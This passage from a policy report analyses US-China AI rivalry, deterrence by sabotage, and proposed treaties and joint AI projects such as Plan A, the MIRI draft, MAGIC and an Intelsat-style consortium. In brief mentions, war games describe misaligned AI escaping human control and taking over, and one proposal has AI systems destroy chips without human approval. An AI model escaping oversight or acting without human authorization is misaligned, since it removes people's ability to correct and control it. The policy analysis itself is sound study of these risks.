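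Spending on protection can itself be dangerous. Strong defences make an attack on a data centre less likely to work and so less tempting, but if those defences will take two years to build, a rival has a reason to attack now. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, though anyone seeking a secure lead would want to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be one who does not.

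### How likely is an attack?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a later review of the debate, Delaney breaks the theory into three steps. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

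These are one researcher's judgments. Together they also imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war. Delaney expects the danger to be greatest if the change in AI takes months or years. If progress is faster, China might notice too late to respond, and if it is slower, the United States might never get a decisive lead.

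Work from 2026 has not settled whether China would attack to stop a rival's AI project. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over research that looks harmless. However, they think the risk would be much higher if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is claimed by China. A race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already disabled some of its defences.

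Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that Washington should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, whoever is ahead, partly by making the US AI industry more resilient.

### Rivals that let others pull ahead

States have often watched a rival grow stronger without attacking it. The United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear programme during its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, or in the following years before the Soviet Union acquired hydrogen bombs.

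American leaders considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In the letter, which Powell quotes, Eisenhower wondered whether Americans might have a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate", though he never started one. Powell uses the letter to illustrate another reason for war, which does not require a sudden shift in power. A state may attack because war looks cheaper than paying for deterrence forever.

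The Soviet Union did not go to war to stop its own decline and collapse between 1989 and 1991. But Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor counted only wars, and to judge how dangerous a shift in power is, we would also need to count the shifts that ended peacefully.

The peaceful cases show that a declining state does not always attack. They do not contradict Powell's condition, because a war with the Soviet Union would have been very costly and the Soviet nuclear arsenal took years to grow. Some American officials also expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did, and a government cannot act to prevent a shift it does not expect. But the condition is hard to test because nobody can measure p2, c or k, so a large enough estimate of the costs can explain any peace after the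 fact. It is more useful for showing what raises the risk of war than for predicting when one will start.

The Soviet bomb also differed from the AI lead that worries China. It ended an American monopoly but left the United States able to defend itself, so the peace that followed was tolerable. A decisive strategic advantage would leave China unable to defend itself against the leader. It is uncertain whether AI can provide one, partly because China has nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in the Perry World House volume that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's measures to protect its weapons. If so, an American lead might be about as tolerable to China as the Soviet bomb was to the United States.

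Governments have been more willing to attack when they expected little harm in return. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, when neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An open Chinese strike on American data centres would be closer to the Soviet case, because it could lead to nuclear war. A covert cyberattack would be closer to Stuxnet, and states already carry out cyberattacks on each other. Sabotage is therefore much more likely than a deliberate war, but it could still lead to war. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders could not be sure how much damage to an AI project would provoke that response.

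## What would an early agreement to limit AI contain?

Two research groups have worked out in detail how the United States and China could limit each other's AI projects by agreement instead of sabotage, which is dangerous. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would slow the most advanced work for about a decade. A draft treaty from MIRI would halt that work until researchers could make superintelligence safe, which might take several decades.

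### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year story about what governments should do, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader and a former OpenAI employee, explained the thinking behind it in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

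In the story, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, when AI is close to taking over AI research. They halt all new training for about six months. Engineers convert existing data centres so that they can only run finished models, and companies start building new ones that outsiders can monitor. Training then resumes under a ceiling on model capabilities, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again once AI outperforms top human experts, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment in guarded data centres. Researchers solve alignment by about 2040, and development continues to superintelligence. If they hadn't, the pause would have continued.

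This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the story, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2033, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2037.

Each government would declare where its AI chips were and let the other inspect them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the Plan A story, explains that this might work because only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of them.

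Companies would also publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though not the finished models or their customers' conversations. Kokotajlo wants academics and rival companies to check the work, because a few government auditors might miss a dangerous experiment or believe a company's reassurances.

Finally, an agreement could let each side disable or destroy the other's new chips if the deal failed. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the race resumed, it would start with far more compute than before. To prevent that, engineers could design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. American companies could also build their new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, while Chinese companies built theirs in a country such as Canada. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying the data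 centres would then be very expensive but kill few people.

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a range of 3–15% from individual authors, along with their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In the story, the agreement has to last eleven years, so by that estimate it would have only about even odds of surviving intact until 2040.

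### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit AI training by the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The threshold for the ban is low even by the standards of early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

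Anyone whose chips had more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Running at half its top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit, above which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach the upper limit, above which runs are banned. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

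These limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run using 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now could match one using about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes monitoring harder, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

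The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the treaty, and could admit others later. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly, though with only two, either country could presumably block a change. The two governments would encourage other states to join by offering security and access to AI. If that failed, they could use sanctions or disrupt a dangerous project.

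### What would the leader give up?

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How capable AI may become each year | Size of training runs, and research towards superintelligence |
| Who decides | Each government for its own companies, under pressure from the others | Executive Council, starting with the United States and China |
| How the parties check | Chip inspections and published research | Chip inspections, interviews and intelligence |
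| What the United States gives up | Its lead in algorithms and much of its lead in compute | The ability to extend its lead by training better models |
| When it ends | Around 2040, if researchers solve alignment | No date, but the parties could agree on conditions |

The United States would keep its compute lead under Plan A, as Kokotajlo says, but the lead would be much smaller. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, cites the project's own figures, in which the US share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The US advantage would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. Kokotajlo also calls the published algorithms a serious concession to China, though he suspects that Chinese spies are getting most of them anyway.

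Under the MIRI draft, American companies could keep running the models they already had but could not train better ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's technological lead. They accept this because they think racing would be more dangerous for everyone, including the winner.

The two proposals also differ in how they would settle disputes. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. Kokotajlo answers that governments would see everything and then argue case by case, using tariffs and other ordinary pressure unless a project was frightening enough to justify destroying compute. He expects this to be messy, but he worries most that regulators will mistake a dangerous AI system for a safe one and approve it.

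### How would the limits end?

A pause needs a rule for ending it, and past treaties offer little guidance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence and the environment. None of the treaties named conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or allowed a state to withdraw.

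Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their limits, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an agreed method for controlling superintelligence. Finke points out that such progress is difficult to judge. Companies would work to meet the wording of a condition rather than its purpose, and governments might disagree with any panel of experts.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to choose between accepting those conditions, extending the agreement by two years and letting it end. Any party could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

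A five-year term may be easier to accept than an indefinite pause, but a country that became much stronger during those years could demand better terms for renewal, which is the risk Forethought saw in agreements made in stages. Finke also notes that companies expecting the agreement to expire could spend the last part of it preparing to race. The MIRI draft does not expire automatically, and Scher and colleagues argue that leaders could end a long halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough.

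Finke thinks a larger gap between the leader and its nearest rival would let the parties choose conditions that track the real risks more closely, even if those conditions were harder to verify. This somewhat supports seeking a lead first, but Finke's reasoning assumes that the leader mainly wants to reduce those risks. A leader that mainly wanted to win could use its stronger position to demand an easy exit from the agreement.

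### Would anyone destroy the chips?

In Plan A, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new chips, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

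The power to destroy the chips would stop a country from breaking the deal only if governments were willing to use it. If the United States broke the deal, China could wreck the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and join the race. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack could also deter China from punishing the violation. Forethought adds that retaliation would leave each country with the older chips it had kept in storage, which would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

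Kokotajlo wants destruction to cause severe economic damage, so that no government resorts to it over a trade dispute. A government would act only if it feared a rival's project more than an economic collapse. He concedes that a government might hold back if a project was probably safe, but thinks even this would be better than the present race. His argument is strongest while both governments fear losing control of AI, and that fear could fade after a change of president. Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but would leave software to decide whether to destroy much of the world economy.

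Forethought leans towards the opposite design, which bans new data centres and chip factories but lets software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but still prefers to add chips, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and partly because extra compute could make safer but less efficient designs practical. Forethought's best reply is that governments could start by allowing software progress and switch to adding chips if that progress looked too dangerous. Switching the other way would mean demolishing data centres that much of the economy had come to rely on.

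### Could a secret project win?

A government that cheated on Plan A could use only the chips that inspectors had missed. Alexander reports that the project estimates a secret programme with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that if such a small programme could build superintelligence in two years, today's huge data centres could probably do it in months. Anyone who fears hidden projects should therefore fear an open race even more. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it does not show that governments would keep to it.

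The 1.5% figure may be optimistic. Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggled chips made up around 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors would probably find many of them in large data centres, and those chips will be a smaller share of the total by 2029. Kokotajlo worries, however, that the Chinese government may not know where all its chips are, and so be unable to prove that it was complying. He wants Washington either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them.

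Better algorithms could make even a few hidden chips dangerous. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement thinks researchers will probably find a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants to make it a crime to spread advanced knowledge of AI. Another asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly using such a method if only they knew about it. The MIRI draft would ban research that could lead to such a method, though new ideas are easy to hide.

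### Would open research be enough?

Publishing AI research could bring some of the benefits of a slowdown even without a limit on progress. A company gains less from a new method if its rivals can copy it immediately. Publication could also help outsiders spot dangerous experiments sooner. But it would not stop companies from racing to build more data centres, and the country with the most chips would gain the most from each published idea. Kokotajlo considers openness the second most important part of Plan A, after preventing an intelligence explosion.

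Kokotajlo's co-authors disagreed about how much openness the plan needed, and some thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. Kokotajlo cites one of the group's war games, in which the two countries cut the compute available for AI development without seeing how companies used it. They made little progress on alignment over several years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. One game cannot settle the matter, and the slow progress may have had another cause, since the players also left too few people able to work with the AI systems.

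Openness eases the monitoring problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because inspectors have fewer secrets to learn once companies have published their methods. But hidden projects can use those methods too. Kokotajlo describes a possible alternative in which Chinese inspectors would bring a device containing their own AI into an American data centre. The AI would examine everything, report only whether the company had broken a rule, and leave no copy of what it had seen. American inspectors would do the same in China. Nobody has yet built a device that both governments could trust.

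### What would delay cost?

Stopping AI would also postpone its benefits, which could include new medicines and much faster economic growth. Alexander argues that a long delay has its own dangers. Agreements tend to break down, secret projects would have more time to advance, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let ordinary university laboratories train dangerous models. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent. Alexander thinks a delay of a few decades could be justified despite these dangers, but not one of centuries.

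Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take. A five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still be too short. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a complete halt mainly because he doubts a halt would last, and he says evidence of stable agreements lasting decades could change his mind. The choice between the two proposals therefore depends heavily on how long hostile governments can keep a deal.

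### Can anyone assume the political will?

Friedman objects that a story meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy requires. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that a story without unlikely events would be even less likely. But Friedman's objection would apply even if every forecast contained surprises. Plan A may show how a deal could work if both governments wanted one, but it is weak evidence that they will want one.

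One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that politicians will see AI policy as a question about China, and thinks they might find it easier and more popular to take over the AI companies. Kokotajlo answers that governments can change direction quickly. He notes that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models, and that a US-Soviet alliance seemed impossible until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

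The group has run about 100 war games, most of which begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. In many of them, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped human control. That delay is a reason to prepare an agreement in advance. The games are poor evidence of what governments would do, though, because players lose nothing by shutting down a data centre. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their treaty now, so they propose starting with smaller steps to build trust and openness.

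### What depends on signing early?

The MIRI draft works only if governments sign before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, limiting new training would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to control who could run it, which would be much more intrusive. Waiting would also leave inspectors more chips to find and allow more time to build secret facilities. The draft's two-member council gives China the same formal standing as the United States, which a much stronger United States would have little reason to accept.

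Plan A depends on China seeing that it is losing. Kokotajlo thinks Beijing will probably refuse a deal while it believes its position will improve with time, and may accept one when it realises American chips will keep the United States ahead. He suspects Washington is less likely to want a deal because it is ahead. So the American lead would have to be clear enough to worry China but not large enough to make the United States feel safe. The deal must also come before American AI takes over AI research. After that, publishing the methods would be a much greater concession, and destroying new chips would not erase what the systems had already discovered.

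Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the deal in his story. He now wishes the story had begun with American regulation, followed by an offer to China. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He argues that Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

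Scher and colleagues, by contrast, estimated in 2025 that a complete American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Both arguments could be right, since a follower with less to copy may slow down but still reach the point where the leader stopped. American regulation would show Beijing that Washington was serious, but it would also shrink the lead that might persuade China to sign. Kokotajlo proposes that Washington open talks as it regulates and aim to agree on matching Chinese rules within four weeks.

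## Why would leading and lagging states join a shared AI project?

Plan A and the MIRI draft would both have the United States give up some or all of its lead in return for a safer world. In a shared project, several governments would fund and govern one advanced AI effort and divide its earnings, so members would also own part of something valuable. People often call this "a CERN for AI", but the projects they have in mind would require very different sacrifices from the leading country.

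### What people mean by a CERN for AI

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about 25 member states. Together they contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year, in proportion to their national incomes, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's physicists publish their results, so countries that pay nothing can use them too.

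The latest European plan is close to this model. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much compute for universities. It will start with more than €1 billion, and private partners such as the chip company AMD have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

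The governments also plan to give EFAI 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip were as good as an Nvidia H100, EFAI would have about a seventh of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus and 1% of Colossus 2's. EFAI would not restrict anyone else's work, so the United States would lose nothing from it.

Some people use "shared AI project" to mean a joint laboratory that would work only on AI safety, while others want a joint project with a monopoly on the most advanced systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to use more than a set amount of compute to train AI. Its member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs, and would later track AI chips and deny them to countries that stayed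 out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would be unaffected.

MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest models in 2023. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. Even this work could be risky to share, because a leaked method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable.

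Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, but they do not discuss whether either would agree. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* builds on MAGIC by proposing an international body to control compute, and combines this with the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

### How the United States shared its satellites

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, as a model to complement CERN. They chose it partly because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, not scientific or military ones.

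The United States could have built that network alone. It had the best communications satellites, and COMSAT, the company it set up to run the system, raised $200 million from investors. AT&T was planning a private network, which would probably have been ready sooner but would have served mostly rich countries. President Kennedy's government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system Washington imposed on them would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed other countries' consent to reserve radio frequencies and build ground stations.

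In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with 12.5% of the votes. If they still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% on some questions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

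European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that their technology was not good enough. They accepted the American terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969, and new agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a clear lead will sometimes share a valuable technology, and that others will accept its terms. However, America's partners were allies, and the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a much smaller system of its own in 1971. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink, which made it reasonable for Europe to wait for better terms. If an AI lead were going to grow, a promise to renegotiate later would be worth much less to the weaker members, and might harm them.

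### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill sets out the most detailed design for a joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members. Five, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with one another. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later.

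The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the one at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether.

The monopoly need not last long. MacAskill mainly wants the project to be far enough ahead to slow down during an intelligence explosion, and thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Members would have to replace the temporary arrangement with a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

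Countries would get votes according to their share of the equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained forbidden models or attacked a member. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

Most questions would need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought expects that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions would still bring most of the benefits of an international project.

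The partners' power to block decisions depends on the details of the voting rule. The nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed. If no country outside the founding group voted with the United States, almost any of its eight partners could therefore block a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares dropped out of the count, the American share would rise to at least 67.5%, and the United States could reach two-thirds by itself. The only remaining check would be the separate requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out.

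Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut the data centres down. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with further notes, MacAskill concedes that the US government might not accept this. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and destroy its own share if others broke the agreement.

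### Why not one government, private companies or the UN?

MacAskill objects to a project run by the American government alone mainly because it could give one president too much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. If several democracies controlled the project and one of them became authoritarian, the others could resist. But a joint project would probably be slower, more bureaucratic and harder to protect from spies.

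Private companies might innovate faster and keep power less concentrated, but they would continue racing one another. Forethought expects the American government to take over any company that got close to AGI. The government would then have to set up a state project in a hurry, without allies.

A project led by the United Nations would represent far more people and be more likely to include China. Forethought prefers a smaller group because the United States would probably never hand over so much power, and because disputes in the Security Council could paralyse the project. It also worries that worldwide control would favour authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. People's views on governing their own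 country are weak evidence of how their diplomats would vote on AI, so the argument that the United States would not consent is stronger.

MacAskill calls a group of nine countries unrepresentative and unjust, and supports it only because he thinks it may be the best feasible option. He has also become less sure that any joint project is desirable, because he now thinks that companies may have good commercial reasons to solve alignment and that a software-only intelligence explosion may be relatively muted.

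### What the leader would compare

The United States would gain money, talent and chips by joining. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and partners would help pay for it. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and a joint project could give the United States priority access to chips and deny them to its rivals. Foreign researchers might also be more willing to help build a system that their own governments partly controlled.

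The United States would have to share the winnings and accept vetoes on a few important questions. To compare this with its reservation value, we can treat the project's equity as a claim on the 10,000 units in the earlier example. The American share of 52% would be worth 5,200 units if the project won, and the United States would get 1 unit if China won. With logarithmic values, joining is better than racing alone if the project is at least 1.08 times as likely to win as the United States would be alone.

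| American chance of winning alone | Chance the project must offer, logarithmic values | Chance the project must offer, linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 96% |
| 80% | 86% | Over 100% |
| 90% | 97% | Over 100% |
| 95% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

If its own chances are 50%, a cautious American government needs only a little help from its allies to make the project worthwhile. At 90%, the allies would have to remove most of the remaining risk, and above about 93% nothing they could offer would be enough. A government with linear values would lose interest once its own chances passed 52%.

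These figures leave out the benefits of sharing that do not depend on winning, such as legitimacy and a check on future presidents. American leaders may also misjudge what is at stake. MacAskill thinks they will probably expect AI to be about as important as electricity. They would then care more about sharing the cost, and take threats from other countries less seriously, than if they foresaw an intelligence explosion.

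### What close and distant laggards would compare

The other eight founders would each hold an average of 1.9% of the equity, or about 188 units. That is very little next to the American share but far more than the one unit a losing state gets in the example. If the project were sure to win, an ally with logarithmic values would join unless it had at least a 57% chance of winning by itself, and even an ally with linear values would join unless its chance was above about 2%. Joining would give an ally access to the best models and insurance against an American monopoly.

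The states closest behind the United States would want to join even if the American lead were much larger, but the United States would have less reason to let them in. Their best bargaining asset is their place in the chip supply chain. Forethought points out that this position could lose its value once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI or had its own chip industry, so an ally that wants good terms should bargain before then.

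States far behind the leaders have no such asset. MacAskill would split half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing equally among them and divide the other half by population. If every country qualified, a country the size of Kenya would get about 6 units. That is more than half of what the United States and China each control today in the example, because the prize is so large. Kenya would have no vote and no way to demand more.

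Such countries can still be useful as a group. A ban on dangerous training works better if it covers every country where someone could build a data centre. In the 1960s, developing countries had equal votes in the body that allocated radio frequencies. Countries like these also have more bargaining power if two great powers are competing for their support.

### Would China be better off inside?

Forethought's proposal invites China to join but does not make it a founding member, because MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely, so Taiwan would have no founder's vote or shutdown switch, even though it makes many of the chips the project would rely on. Taiwan could still buy equity under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it already uses in trade bodies, and might get a lower price in return for chip factories.

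As a member, China could buy frontier chips and collect a share of the profits. But even if it bought all of the available 23%, the founders would hold 67%, just enough to outvote it on major decisions. The MIRI draft would instead make the United States and China equal members of its council.

China could also stay out, stop training frontier models and remain in good standing. It would then get about 90 units because of its large population. With logarithmic values, it would prefer this to racing if its chance of winning the race were below about 49%. If China accepted and stopped racing, the project would be sure to win, and the United States would prefer the project to racing alone as long as its odds of winning alone were below 93%. On these assumptions, both governments would accept the terms if the American odds were between about 51% and 93%.

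A moderate American lead therefore helps this deal, but a very large one prevents it. With linear values, there are no odds at which both would agree. The calculation also assumes that China would trust the project to deliver what it promised. The proposal offers countries in good standing a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but an outsider could not shut down the data centres and would hold no part of the model. If Beijing thought the promise had a one-in-four chance of being kept, the offer would be worth about 3 units to it, less than its reservation value of 6.3 when the United States has an 80% chance of winning.

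MacAskill's plan amounts to bargaining now with America's allies and making China an offer from a position of strength. Like Amodei's proposed coalition, it would share chips among its members and withhold them from rivals. It would also bar countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade, which China might well see as an attempt to hold it down.

### China's own organisation

China has already set up an international AI body, though its purpose is different. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. The 37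 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam, but none of MacAskill's nine founders or the seven countries behind EFAI.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are training people, matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN's work on AI. It promises joint research and open-source software, but has no plan to build advanced AI jointly or to limit its members' training runs. China therefore gives up little by taking part. It can still race to build advanced AI, and it may gain customers and influence over technical standards.

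WAICO also offers something now to states that are far behind in AI. At its launch conference, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards, since most have little AI capability of their own.

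WAICO could make an American-led project harder to enforce. A country that lost access to American AI could turn to China for models and training, so exclusion would hurt it less. Weaker states can also ask both sides for a better offer, which they had little chance to do with the superpowers over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Could allies threaten to build their own?

MacAskill suggests that American allies form a group before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could then threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival system. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of nearly everything.

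Airbus shows that a rival project can succeed. France, Germany, Spain and Britain created it partly to avoid depending on American airliners, and it now has most of the market. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites Airbus and CERN as precedents for countries it calls "bridge powers" to pool their resources and build advanced AI. It argues that businesses want AI they can rely on and control, and that countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to provide it.

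But Airbus took decades to overtake Boeing, and an EU envoy gives Europe far less time in AI, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a group, including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, that wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030. That would be a larger share than China has had since 2022, and would make a threat to build a rival system believable, whereas EFAI's 11,400 chips are too few to do so. Until Europe has far more compute, its threat to withhold chip-making machines is much stronger than its threat to compete.

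### Free riders, stolen models and slow votes

An open laboratory like EFAI cannot keep its discoveries from countries that did not pay for them, so American and Chinese companies will be able to use whatever it publishes. CERN's members accept this because knowledge of particle physics does not give anyone an advantage over them. A project could instead sell its services, as Intelsat did. MacAskill deliberately accepts some free riding because he wants outsiders to gain more from good behaviour than from stealing or racing. Under his proposal, India would get about 90 units without investing anything, nearly half as much as the average founding ally.

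Theft is a bigger danger, because anyone who stole a trained model would have the project's main product. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's machines kept off the internet and its scientists' work compartmentalized. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that governments can keep large secrets. But Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which weakens the example.

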